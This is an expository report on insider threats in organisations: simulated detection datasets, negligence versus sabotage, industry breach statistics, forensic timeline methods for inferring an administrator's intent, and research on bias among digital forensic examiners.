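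Glasser and Lindauer (2013), in *Bridging the Gap*, made the data by simulating the logs of every workstation in a large organization over 500 days. Each simulated employee had friends, interests, fixed personality traits and a changing level of job satisfaction, which all influenced the employee's behavior. For example, less satisfied employees became less punctual. They then added a small number of attacks devised with counterintelligence experts. In one, layoffs hit an employee's group, the employee's job satisfaction drops, and the angry employee uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. The logs show the coworkers' accounts disappearing, the employee's hours becoming less regular and the uploads.

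The method exposes nobody's private data, other researchers can repeat the experiments, and everyone knows which accounts are malicious. But a detector that learns from these logs that unpunctual people steal documents has only rediscovered a rule that Glasser and Lindauer put there. They acknowledge this limit, describing some of their theories of human behavior as "unvalidated but plausible". For example, they note that the data can show whether a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most often, but not whether those users are more likely to be malicious.

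In a company of 10,000, that 0.1% is always ten people, even in a year with no attackers at all.

A high score on this test is also no evidence that a detector can tell malice from negligence. Glasser and Lindauer define insider threats as malicious acts, so all the labeled incidents are malicious. A detector can learn from them to separate attacks from ordinary work, but it gets no labeled examples of harmful mistakes, such as an administrator accidentally deleting the wrong database.

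Using a language model as the detector does not remove this limitation. A language model can read emails and file names in addition to counting events, which might in principle reveal a motive. But Glasser and Lindauer warn that the text they generated is suitable only for testing software that identifies topics, and that testing for sentiment would need a different approach. Their generated emails are therefore a poor test of whether a language model can recognize resentment.

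An experiment at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, addressed intent more directly. According to Cummings and colleagues, Caputo and colleagues ran a double-blind experiment with a control group, in which volunteer employees acted as either malicious or benign insiders while seeking similar information. The two groups went about the task somewhat differently, in ways that could help security staff distinguish their motives. This is encouraging, but the volunteers were acting, and the experiment compared malicious insiders with people who had benign reasons for seeking the information, not with people who cause damage by mistake.

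### Whether monitoring breeds the grievance

If grievances lead to sabotage, an employer that monitors its staff closely may add to the risk. CERT's researchers have worried about this from the start. Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004) quotes the banking report's warning against creating "an environment of mistrust". Moore and colleagues wrote that excessive monitoring can make employees feel that "Big Brother" is watching, and that low trust can damage morale and productivity.

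*Understanding Insider Risk*, a later CERT presentation (Osterritter, 2022), goes further and says that relying only on constraints, monitoring and punishment "can exacerbate the threat it is intended to mitigate". Osterritter recommends adding what CERT calls positive deterrence, which means giving employees reasons to act in the organization's interests. Employers can do this by treating people fairly, recognizing good work, communicating respectfully and having supervisors support their staff.

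Osterritter says that positive deterrence can reduce insider incidents compared with control alone, but gives no figures for the effect. CERT researchers have used system dynamics to simulate how positive incentives affect disgruntled insiders. A simulation can show that the idea is coherent, but its results depend on what the modelers assume about how employees respond to better treatment. If a survey finds that employees who feel supported misbehave less, the support may be the reason, but supervisors may also be less supportive toward people who misbehave.

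The trust trap gives defenders of monitoring a strong reply, because an employer that stops looking will not find the secret account or the sabotaged backup. The CERT practices in Osterritter's presentation also include monitoring employees' actions and establishing baselines of normal behavior, alongside positive incentives, and Osterritter says that each organization needs its own balance. Logs can also protect employees. Without them, the administrator in the Friday case might be unable to show that she had connected to the wrong server.

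A common compromise is to log everyone lightly and watch closely only those who give cause for concern. Moore and colleagues recommend this, with policies in place beforehand and advice from the legal department. It is less intrusive for most people, but in the example of 10,000 employees, about 1,000 of the 1,004 people flagged would still be innocent. Closer monitoring will turn up undocumented software, missed backups and personal browsing among them too, and someone who already suspects them could easily read these as technical precursors.

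Some of the measures that Moore and colleagues propose avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to judge an employee's character. A company can regularly audit its accounts, change shared passwords when someone leaves and keep a list of who has access to what. These measures would have closed the route Ian used, and employees have little reason to resent them. But Moore and colleagues based their countermeasures on expert opinion. They could rarely obtain data on whether such measures worked, and they say the cases do not establish how effective the measures are.

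## Insiders who cause harm without meaning to

CERT's studies of saboteurs left out people who did similar damage by accident. In 2013 its researchers began collecting those cases too, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. In a survey by the security company AlgoSec, more than 40% of security professionals had said their greatest worry was employees accidentally endangering the organization, for example by leaking data. But few people had studied this problem, according to *Unintentional Insider Threat* (2014), in which Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues present the first results.

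Their working definition has four parts. An unintentional insider threat is someone who:

1. is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner;
2. has or had authorized access to the organization's network, system or data;
3. acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent;
4. unwittingly causes harm to the organization's resources, or makes serious future harm substantially more likely.

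The first two parts match CERT's definition of a malicious insider, so the whole difference lies in the person's state of mind.

### The first 35 incidents

The researchers found 35 incidents with enough information to analyze. In 49% of them, an insider accidentally disclosed sensitive information, such as by posting it on a public website or emailing it to the wrong person. Another 28% involved lost or stolen equipment, such as laptops and memory cards. In 17%, an outsider got in by deceiving an insider, for instance with a fake email. The remaining 6% involved lost, stolen or discarded paper records.

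That 6% is two of the 35 incidents. Greitzer and colleagues call the results preliminary. Even if the 35 had been a random sample of all accidents, accidental disclosures could easily have made up anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds of the total. The sample was not random, because the cases came from public sources and CERT's own database, so an accident that the employer dealt with quietly had little chance of being included.

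The four categories also leave out accidents like the one in the Friday case, where an administrator deleted the wrong databases, even though the definition covers harm to availability. An investigator will learn almost nothing from this sample about how accidental deletions usually look.

### Employees who were deceived

Social engineering means manipulating people into doing something harmful without realizing it. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (2014), by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, describes 28 cases, 25 of them from news articles. In one, someone posing as a manufacturing company's bank asked for information to deal with a security problem. An employee clicked on a link and entered confidential details, which the thieves used to transfer money to several countries. The bank reversed 70% of the losses, and the company recovered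 the rest by suing the bank.

In another case, a government organization had trained its staff extensively after a phishing attack (a fraudulent email that appears to come from a trusted sender), but a second attack using an email about employee benefits still succeeded. The database also includes deceived bank customers, although the researchers concede that customers are not necessarily insiders.

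*Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by the CERT Insider Threat Team, reports that the collection had grown to 110 cases by July 2014. Of these, 44 (40%) began with phishing or other social engineering, compared with 17% in the first sample. Between the two counts, the team had searched specifically for such cases and widened the category to include attacks that used stolen passwords instead of malicious software, so the increase doesn't show that deception was becoming more common.

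The attacker used malicious software in 23 of the 44 cases and the victim's credentials in the other 21. The same incident can therefore involve both an unintentional insider and a compromised account. If the administrator in the Friday case had typed her password into a fake login page on Thursday, and an intruder had used it to do the deleting, she would be the unintentional insider.

The team could not show a statistically significant difference between industries, and said organizations are reluctant to report such incidents. It recommended a confidential database where organizations would report accidents and near misses, as many hospitals and manufacturers already do. The database could supply some of the missing information about ordinary mistakes if employees felt safe admitting them.

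### Workload, fatigue and confusing tools

Greitzer and colleagues also reviewed research on the conditions that make accidents more likely. Heavy workloads tire people, which leads them to make more errors. Time pressure impairs even well-trained staff. People with a lot of email are more likely to respond to a phishing message. Some employers have inadequate procedures or communicate them badly, and many security tools are so confusing that employees use them wrongly or work around them. Stress also narrows attention, so a stressed administrator may not notice the server's name at the top of her window.

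A shorter version of the phishing report, also called *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), describes an employee at a Fortune 500 company who accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of the company's production, shipping and supplier-price forecasts to a writer at the industry's largest trade magazine. She had been working late on a quarterly forecast and meant to send the spreadsheet to her boss. The next morning she found a reply from the writer thanking her for the data, and she told her boss immediately.

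CERT's cases provide little evidence about what causes these incidents. Fatigue is a plausible cause, for example, but news articles seldom mention how tired someone was. The CERT Insider Threat Team asks readers to take "contributing factor" to mean "potential contributing factor", because its research generally hasn't shown that the factors cause incidents. The findings on personality are especially uncertain. One paper cites research suggesting that people who are open to new experiences are less susceptible to social engineering, and another cites research suggesting the opposite.

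Stress also appears before sabotage, as in the grievance models, so finding it does little to distinguish malicious insiders from negligent ones. Greitzer and colleagues include anger and disgruntlement among the conditions that may impair an employee's judgment of risk. Theis lists previous rule violations as a possible warning sign of both sabotage and unintentional harm.

### The guard who skipped the badges

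The researchers' own example shows a weak point in their definition. A guard doesn't check every badge and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The researchers count the guard as nonmalicious because he meant no harm, even if he knowingly broke a rule.

The original 2013 definition covered the guard, because it required only that a person cause harm, or make it more likely, without malicious intent. The team later added "unwittingly" to emphasize that such insiders largely don't know or understand the impact of what they do, but it still included the guard.

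One could defend this by saying that the guard knew about the rule but not about the arsonist. That works for the fire itself, but less well for the part of the definition about making serious harm more likely, because a guard presumably knows that skipping badge checks makes it easier for the wrong person to get in. If he was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead, he was reckless rather than malicious or unwitting. The same is true of the administrator who deleted the databases without approval, if she suspected they might be in use.

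*Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of computer users about breaking security rules on purpose but without malice. People were more willing to break the rules if it helped them get their work done, if they saw little security risk and if their workgroup found it acceptable. The prospect of punishment had no significant effect. The survey measured stated intentions, which may differ from behavior, but it suggests that an employer who wants fewer deliberate violations should look at the rule and the workload before increasing the penalty.

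Security Magazine calls this behavior "negligence" in CISA's sense of the word, not the *Model Penal Code*'s. The magazine's examples are taking work home to meet a deadline and moving documents through a consumer file-sharing service.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents, offered a clearer vocabulary in *Human Error* (1990). He divided unsafe acts into four types:

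| Type | What happens | In the deleted databases |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person does something other than what she intended | She means to click on the test server and clicks on the one below it |
| Lapse | The person forgets something | She plans to check for recent activity, takes a phone call and forgets |
| Mistake | The person does what she intended, but the plan is wrong | She deletes the databases because an outdated inventory lists them as old copies |
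| Violation | The person deliberately departs from a rule | She deletes them without her colleague's approval |

Slips, lapses and mistakes are errors, while a violation is a choice to break a rule. Reason put sabotage in a separate category, for people who intend the damage as well as the rule-breaking. CERT's unintentional category can contain all four types in the table, so an employer learns little from the label alone about what to do. A clearer screen might prevent a slip and a checklist might prevent a lapse, but neither would do much to stop people from skipping an approval step that everyone finds too slow.

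One incident can involve more than one type. The hurried administrator committed a violation when she skipped the approval and made a mistake when she concluded that the databases were old copies.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

Reason also wanted a fair way to decide when to blame someone. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he recommended a substitution test, which he took from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines a competent peer with similar training and experience in the person's place, and asks whether the peer would have acted differently, knowing only what the person could have known at the time. If not, blaming the person is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

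In the Friday case, the investigator could ask several administrators to delete test databases from a harmless copy of the system, with the same screen and labels, without telling them what had gone wrong. If most of them choose the wrong server, the company should change the labels. If none do, the investigator has more reason to ask what was different about that night. This test is better than asking colleagues what they would have done, because people who know about an accident tend to think they would have avoided it.

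Phishing experiments approximate a substitution test by measuring how many people fall for the same email. Greitzer and colleagues report that various studies found response rates of 3% to 11%. But in an experiment with 487 Indiana University students, 72% fell for the email, possibly because it was more sophisticated. An employee who falls for an email that fools 72% of people has done what most of her peers would do, but that excuse is weaker if the email fools only 3%.

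The test has a serious flaw when a bad practice is common. If every administrator at the company skips the approval step on busy evenings, she passes because her peers would have done the same. That is a good reason not to fire her alone, but it doesn't make the practice reasonable. If all the guards skip badge checks, each of them passes the test, but the building is still easy to enter. The *Model Penal Code* compares people with a reasonable person, who may be more careful than a typical one, so a whole team can be negligent.

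A saboteur could exploit the same flaw in the substitution test. If nobody gets approval for deletions, one who deletes databases without approval looks like everyone else. In Reason's procedure, the investigator therefore asks whether the person intended the consequences, and only then applies the test. The test can help to tell a blameless error from a careless one, but it is little use for detecting malice.

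### How much insider harm comes from negligence

Two well-known annual reports give very different figures. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of data breaches to "miscellaneous errors". The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 53% of insider incidents to negligence. Most of the gap comes from what they count:

| | Verizon | Ponemon Institute |
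|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Verizon, which also sells security services | DTEX, a security vendor, as sponsor |
| Source of the cases | Almost 100 contributors, including forensics firms, police and insurers | Interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations |
| What the percentages are shares of | Confirmed disclosures of data, whoever caused them | Insider incidents, including outsiders' use of stolen credentials |
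| Carelessness or error | 8% | 53% |
| Deliberate misuse or malice | 3% ("privilege misuse") | 27% |
| Credential theft | No comparable category | 20% |

Verizon's total includes ransomware gangs and other outside attackers, who cause most breaches. If we count only errors and privilege misuse, errors make up 8 ÷ (8 + 3), or 73%. The same calculation for Ponemon, without credential theft, gives 53 ÷ (53 + 27), or 66%. On this basis, carelessness is roughly two or three times as common as deliberate misuse in both reports.

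Some of that agreement is coincidental, because the reports classify knowing violations differently. Verizon codes its cases with the VERIS framework, where "misuse" means using entrusted access in a way the organization did not intend, with or without malice. Emailing customer records home to finish some work could therefore count as misuse. The Ponemon Institute would probably count it as negligence, since its examples of negligence include not following policies for protecting confidential information. Ponemon's category also covers forgetting to install updates, which in Reason's terms is a lapse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes the category as ranging from ignoring IT warnings to accidentally pressing the wrong button.

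The sources also classify deceived employees differently. CERT would count many of them as unintentional insiders, but Verizon has a separate pattern for social engineering. *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, from Ponemon's sponsor DTEX, puts them with credential theft in a group called "outsmarted" employees. Adding that group to the negligent one would bring Ponemon's unintentional share to as much as 73%.

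The institute describes the 53% for negligence and the 27% for malice as shares of incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine presents them as shares of cost. Negligence did also account for 53% of the average annual cost, or $10.3 million of $19.5 million. But malicious incidents cost $4.7 million, or 24%, so the 27% cannot be a share of cost.

DTEX, which sponsored the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), advertises it with the claim that companies with an insider risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. DTEX therefore has a reason to want insider incidents to look common and expensive, but no obvious reason to want them attributed to negligence rather than malice. All 354 organizations in the study had experienced at least one serious insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are among organizations in general. Verizon's report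 isn't completely separate either, since Verizon thanks three people from DTEX as research partners.

The share of breaches that Verizon attributes to errors fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Between the last two editions, however, the number of these breaches rose from roughly 1,460 to 1,760, while the total grew from 12,195 to more than 22,000. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that employees made fewer harmful errors. Reporting rules also affect the figures. Insiders of all kinds were behind 22% of breaches in education but only 5% in manufacturing, and Verizon warns that differences in regulation and outside scrutiny may explain some of the variation between industries.

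Verizon's 2026 edition also reports that a "human element" was present in 62% of breaches. This measure includes much more than error, although people often quote it as a measure of carelessness. SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* explains that Verizon removed malicious insiders from it in 2024. DomainTools reproduces the 2025 edition's breakdown, in which credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23% and errors in only 14%.

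The Ponemon study's odds of two to one for carelessness over malice may be a poor starting point for investigating the Friday deletions. Those odds cover everything from unpatched laptops to fraud, and the mix for deleted databases could be quite different. Verizon's breach figures don't help either, because deleting a database doesn't disclose data to anyone. The Ponemon figures also depend on what employers concluded about their own incidents, so if employers often mistake sabotage for carelessness, the figures will contain the same error.

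### From "insider threat" to "insider risk"

The Ponemon Institute's *2020 Cost of Insider Threats* (2020) became the *Cost of Insider Risks* in later editions. CERT's researchers were gradually changing terms at about the same time. Theis used both "insider threat" and "insider risk" in the title of a 2020 presentation, and Osterritter used only "insider risk" in the title of one from 2022. In early 2024, the CERT Division was still using both terms on the same web page.

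A threat is something that could cause harm, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Theis argues that an insider program should aim to reduce the risks to an organization's most important assets to an acceptable level. This means looking for weak procedures and missing safeguards as well as suspicious people. Theis credits existing programs with finding broken business processes, but says they struggle to respond early to the conditions that come before harmful acts.

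Using the word "risk" is also kinder to people who make mistakes. An employee who sends a spreadsheet to the wrong address might reasonably object to being called a threat. In 2014, Greitzer and colleagues avoided the usual term "attack vector" for accidents because "attack" implies malice, but they kept "threat".

"Insider threat" already covered accidents before the new label. CERT's unintentional category was part of it, and CISA still defines the term to include "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". The change mostly affects planning. A company can make deletions reversible because databases are valuable and people sometimes delete the wrong ones, without forming a view of any particular administrator. If an administrator does delete databases, the company still needs to know what she intended when it decides whether to discipline her.

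## How investigators read intent from access logs and timelines

An investigator has to infer what the administrator intended on Friday night from what her account did, what else was happening at the time and which explanation fits those facts best. No single standard covers the whole job, but practitioners' guides and research on forensic examiners support roughly this order:

1. Preserve the records.
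2. Tie the account to a person.
3. Correct the clocks and merge the records into one timeline.
4. Reconstruct the person's ordinary work as well as the harmful act.
5. Compare the act with what the person was authorized to do and with the baseline.
6. Write down what each explanation predicts.
7. Look for evidence that separates the explanations.
8. Interview the person.

### Preserving the records

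*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a 2006 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Investigators have to protect electronic logs from the start because people can alter them, and an organization may later need to show that nobody did. The handbook recommends routinely sending logs to a secure central server, which makes it harder for someone who controls one machine to alter its logs. After an incident, the investigator copies the records, notes who handled them and when, and works only on the copies.

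NIST suggests that handling an incident on a database server may be easier if the database administrator is available to answer questions. In the Friday case, the administrator is the person under investigation, so someone else has to explain the system and collect the logs.

Keeney and colleagues described an insider who planted a logic bomb and forged a log entry to blame his supervisor. *Real-world Cases of Insider Threat* (Lewis, Tammariello and Voninski, 2017) describes what appears to be the same case and how it ended. The company suspended the innocent colleague and later fired him. Only a deeper investigation turned up inconsistencies, and the company then fired the culprit too, but nobody prosecuted him.

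### From the account to a person

An account's permission to delete databases doesn't show who was using it. Al-Morjan (2010), in *An Investigation into a Digital Forensic Model*, ran eight simulated email attacks to compare ways of telling an insider from an outsider who has gained an insider's access. Checking for authorized access failed in three of them, and checking where the attack came from failed in five. Comparing the activity with the account owner's job duties failed in only one, because the legitimate and suspicious actions were equal in number.

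This was a small test by the method's inventor, and the method can't tell one coworker from another. But the idea is sensible, because someone who has stolen the administrator's password is unlikely to answer her support tickets between deletions.

inversecos' *How to Investigate Insider Threats (Forensic Methodology)*, a blog post by a working investigator, explains how to do this on a Windows computer. Windows keeps a database of which programs ran, for how long and under which account. Other records show whether the user logged in at the keyboard or remotely, when the computer slept and woke, which Wi-Fi network it joined and whether someone was switching between open programs. In one of the blogger's cases, an employee blamed malware and denied being at the computer, but the computer had woken from hibernation and someone had logged in right before the malicious files ran. In another,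 an employee claimed to have been out of the office when the Wi-Fi records placed the laptop inside it.

These records show where a laptop was more reliably than where its owner was. A colleague who knew the administrator's password could have used her laptop at her desk, so door records would also be useful. Even proof that the administrator was at the keyboard would only rule out someone else. It would not show whether she wanted revenge, was in a hurry or had connected to the wrong server.

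### Correcting the clocks

Even a small clock error can change an investigator's conclusion. Suppose a colleague emailed the administrator on Friday night to warn her that the server was live. The mail server recorded the message at 11:16, two minutes after the deletions, but its clock was three minutes fast. The message actually arrived at 11:13, a minute before the deletions. If she read it and went ahead, she was at least reckless, so the investigator also needs to know when she opened it.

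To find clock errors, the investigator compares the times that two systems recorded for the same event, such as a remote login. The timeline should keep the original times beside the corrected ones so that somebody else can check the arithmetic. Time zones need the same care, since many servers use universal time wherever the office is. Some programs also record when they wrote an entry rather than when the event happened.

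### The ordinary work around the deletion

inversecos suggests building two timelines, one of the malicious activity and one of everything else the person was doing. The blogger's aim is to remove doubt about who was at the computer, but the second timeline can also help with intent. It might show that a disk-space alarm went off at 10:50, that the administrator was answering three support chats at once and that she had an old inventory of databases open. Or it might show that she had spent the evening copying her personal files off the company laptop.

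Investigators have trouble knowing how far back in the logs to look. *A Forensic Framework for Incident Analysis Applied to the Insider Threat* (Blackwell, 2012) retells CERT's training story about Ian of iAssemble, who plants a logic bomb through a coworker's account. In this version, the bomb goes off after three months instead of a week. An investigator who checked only the hour of the deletion might find nobody logged in, and one who went back only to the login used to plant the bomb would suspect the coworker.

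Timelines are often incomplete, and Blackwell says that investigators may therefore have to infer missing events from the pattern they suspect. These inferences are useful for deciding where to search next, but they shouldn't be used to fill in the timeline. If an investigator adds the installation of a backdoor to the timeline because saboteurs often install one, the timeline will look like sabotage whatever happened.

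The investigator can then compare the deletion with what the administrator was allowed to do. Controls on system changes, which are among the 22 practices Gardner and colleagues recommend, should leave a record of what someone requested and who approved it. The written procedure for deleting a database matters just as much, because it may require a step that looks suspicious in the log.

The baseline should come from comparable work. If an administrator deletes three databases, earlier occasions when she cleared out old databases are a better comparison than an ordinary week, in which three deletions may be unusual. The investigator can check how many she deleted on those occasions, the hour, and the order of her steps.

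### What each explanation predicts

Before searching further, the investigator lists every explanation that is still possible and the evidence to expect if it were true. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed this method, which intelligence analysts call the analysis of competing hypotheses. They look mainly for evidence against each explanation and set aside any fact that fits them all equally well, however suspicious it seems.

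Writing the predictions down early also makes them harder to change later. If the investigator has noted that a saboteur would probably keep quiet, a prompt report has to count against sabotage. Without the note, the investigator may be tempted to decide that a clever saboteur would report promptly.

Once the investigator has ruled out an intruder, these are the main signs that help to separate sabotage from carelessness:

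| Sign | Sabotage predicts | Carelessness predicts | Innocent fact that could mimic sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Test runs, hidden accounts or copied data in the days before | Nothing beyond normal preparation for the task | She rehearsed an approved deletion on a test system |
| Choice of targets | The data whose loss would hurt most | Items with similar names or next to each other in a list | The most valuable databases were also the largest, and she needed disk space |
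| Disabled backups | Backups of the same data switched off shortly before | Backups left running | The written procedure requires it |
| Timing around a dismissal | Deletion soon after she learns that she is losing her job | No connection with the date | She was clearing out old files before handing over her work |
| Concealment | Erased log entries, a borrowed account or a false story | Records left alone | The system overwrites old log entries automatically |
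| Repetition after a warning | She continues after understanding the warning | She stops once she understands it | A script repeated the command, or the warning went to a mailbox she never reads |
| Prompt reporting | Silence, or a report only after someone else notices | A report soon after she notices | She didn't notice until Monday, or she was afraid to report it |

None of these signs is decisive. Someone who repeats an action after a warning may be reckless rather than malicious, and a saboteur may seem helpful, like the man who fixed the network before framing his supervisor.

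Evidence about what the administrator knew is often more useful than evidence about her mood. If she had looked up on Thursday which databases held live customer data, she could hardly have believed on Friday that these three were old copies, unless she confused the names. But she may have looked them up to avoid touching them, in which case she may still have connected to the wrong server by mistake.

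### Working out the odds

Suppose the investigator starts by thinking sabotage and carelessness equally likely. The records show that the administrator disabled every backup of the three databases beforehand, that she deleted them after hours and that she reported the loss within minutes. In this invented example, the first fact is 20 times likelier under sabotage than under carelessness, the second is 1.5 times likelier and the third is one fifth as likely. Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives:

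| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of sabotage | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Backups disabled beforehand | 20 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Deletion after hours | 1.5 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| Report within minutes | 1/5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The investigator then reads the company's procedure for deleting a database. A routine step is to disable the backups so that the backup program doesn't report errors about missing data. An administrator who follows the procedure will do this whatever she intends, so the ratio is now 1 instead of 20. With the same access log, the odds become 1 × 1.5 × 1/5, or 0.3 to 1, and the probability of sabotage drops to 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%.

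The starting odds matter less here. If carelessness had at first seemed twice as likely as sabotage, the two results would be 75% and 13% instead of 86% and 23%.

In the 2005 study, 58% of the attacks happened after hours, so the ratio of 1.5 for an after-hours deletion would be about right if 39% of careless deletions also happened then.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weak. In the same study, 73% of the cases showed no technical preparations. If 99% of careless deletions show none either, then finding no preparations has a likelihood ratio of 73 ÷ 99, or about 0.74. That would lower a 50% probability of sabotage only slightly, to 42%.

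Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the items of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that one item doesn't make another more or less likely. Otherwise the second ratio has to take account of the first:

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

For example, the investigator might find that the alerts for the three databases were also off, which on its own would be 20 times more likely under sabotage. Multiplying this ratio by the one for the backups would give 400. But if one maintenance setting switches off both backups and alerts, the alerts were certain to be off once the backups were. The ratio for the alerts, given the backups, is then 1, and the combined ratio is still 20.

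Other witnesses and other evidence can also influence what a witness says. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes research in which witnesses who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi took back their testimony after learning that the suspect had confessed. If the investigator tells a coworker about the disabled backups and the coworker then remembers the administrator being angry, that memory is not fully independent of the log.

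### The interview

The main interview comes last so that the investigator knows which answers the records can confirm. The administrator should describe the evening in her own words before she sees the logs, so she can't fit her story to them. The investigator can then ask what she thought was on the server, why she chose those three databases, what she expected to happen to the backups and when she realized something was wrong.

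Waiting to ask questions is risky because memories fade, and a two-minute conversation might reveal that everyone disables the backups before a deletion. Once the records are safe, the investigator can reasonably ask a colleague who does the same job about facts like that, and leave questions about the administrator's motives until later.

An administrator who had only skipped the approval step might lie about it in the interview to keep her job, so a lie doesn't prove sabotage. Answers the investigator can check are more useful. If she says she relied on an inventory that listed the databases as old copies, the investigator can look at the inventory.

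### What the records leave out

A log records the commands someone ran but not their purpose. Blackwell remarks that the US Department of Justice's method for analyzing digital evidence covers who, what, when, where and how, but not why. The omission is understandable, because an examiner can often answer the first five questions from computer records, but usually has to read emails and talk to colleagues and the administrator herself to learn why.

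A shared account can also make it impossible to tell who acted. If four administrators use the same account, the suspects include all four and anyone they gave the password to. Al-Morjan calls the authorized-access test useless when a password is blank or shared. In survey results that Lewis and colleagues cite, about a third of participants could not identify who was behind an attack, and a quarter did not have enough information to take legal action.

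Gaps in the logs are ambiguous too. Insiders sometimes create them, but a full disk, a restart or a network fault can also stop logs or alerts from arriving. Lewis and colleagues describe a contractor who stole government data after disabling the program that would have sent the computers' logs to a central collection. In another of their cases, an administrator removed staff from the lists that received security alerts, deleted backups and other data, and resigned before anyone found out.

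A gap in the logs is stronger evidence of sabotage when the logging system rarely fails on its own. If saboteurs leave a gap in 40% of cases and the system fails on 20% of ordinary nights, the likelihood ratio is 2. If it fails on only 1% of ordinary nights, the ratio is 40.

Lewis and colleagues suggest searching automatically for computers that fail to send a regular report, which in their example is due every 15 minutes. Another search looks for computers whose log-forwarding program has stopped, but it ignores the hours from 4 to 7 a.m. because of scheduled maintenance. This avoids a false alarm every night, though an administrator who knows the schedule could stop the program at 5 a.m.

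### Fifty-three examiners and the same evidence

Investigators' expectations can affect how they interpret records. Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror of University College London tested this with 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries, mainly Norway, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. The examiners all received the same three-gigabyte evidence file and had four to five hours to analyze it and write a report.

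In the scenario, someone had leaked confidential information. One group of examiners learned that the suspect had confessed. A second learned of a possible motive, a wage dispute in which the suspect had sided with the workers. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that a third group heard that the police thought someone had framed her. A control group received only the scenario.

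Sunde and Dror selected 11 traces in the file, including emails, chats and documents, and counted how many each examiner reported. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that nobody found all 11. About two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and a quarter found four or fewer. The group that thought the suspect might be innocent found the fewest traces, and the one that knew about the wage dispute found the most. The group that knew about the confession found about as many as the control group.

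If examiners found more evidence the guiltier they thought the suspect was, the confession should have had the largest effect. One guess is that a hint of motive gives examiners something to look for, while a confession makes further searching seem unnecessary.

The extra traces found by the group that knew about the wage dispute really were in the file, so that group was more thorough, not wrong. The more worrying result is how much the innocence group missed. The Open University's *CSI*, an article on bias in forensic work, cautions that bias doesn't always lead to error, and that some experiments on it had very few participants, no control group or no measure of accuracy. Sunde and Dror did use a control group, but their 53 examiners were split into four groups of only about 13 each.

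Examiners who had received the same background also disagreed with each other. Sunde and Dror used a measure of agreement on which 0.80 or more counts as strong and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. The highest score for any group's observations was 0.51. A company that hired two examiners for the Friday case might therefore get noticeably different lists of facts, even if it told them both the same story.

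Other tests of examiners have found similar problems. NIST ran a study with two test cases, a phone and a hard drive. Forensic Resources' *results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners* reports that accuracy varied a lot and that completing a certification program was the only attribute associated with better scores. The study also looked at education, laboratory accreditation and whether the examiner worked full time.

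*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

### Safeguards against a biased reading

Investigators are unlikely to avoid bias just by trying hard to be fair. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

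Many of the examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment said they had used competing hypotheses to stay objective. But Sunde says in Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis* that the vast majority had done so only in their heads, which may be why it didn't protect them from bias. She recommends that examiners document each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it.

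None of the examiners' reports expressed a conclusion as a likelihood ratio, but Sunde doubts that adopting them is the most urgent change. Examiners first need reliable ways of finding and evaluating the evidence. The Friday calculation also needs caution, since it is mainly useful for showing that the verdict depends heavily on why the backups were off. A company that wrote "86% likely to be sabotage" in a dismissal letter would be claiming precision it doesn't have.

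An organization can also control what the examiner knows. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value* describes how the US National Commission on Forensic Science distinguished task-relevant from task-irrelevant background information. Task-relevant information changes how probable the evidence is under at least one explanation. Task-irrelevant information doesn't, but it may affect how likely the examiner thinks each explanation is before considering the evidence.

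By this test, the deletion procedure is relevant because it makes disabled backups much more likely if the administrator was careless, but a manager's opinion that the administrator is "the type" is irrelevant. A company could give the log examiner the procedure and leave the personnel file with a case manager, who would consider it after the examiner reports.

Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded is Dror and Kukucka's method for controlling the order in which examiners receive information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners see only information relevant to their task. They start with the evidence itself and form an opinion before receiving anything else. They then receive the rest in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

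Delaying irrelevant information may not prevent bias if investigators still see it eventually. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience in risk assessment, to use a standard scale to judge a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending. Irrelevant details biased their judgments, and showing those details only after people had completed the scale did not reduce the bias.

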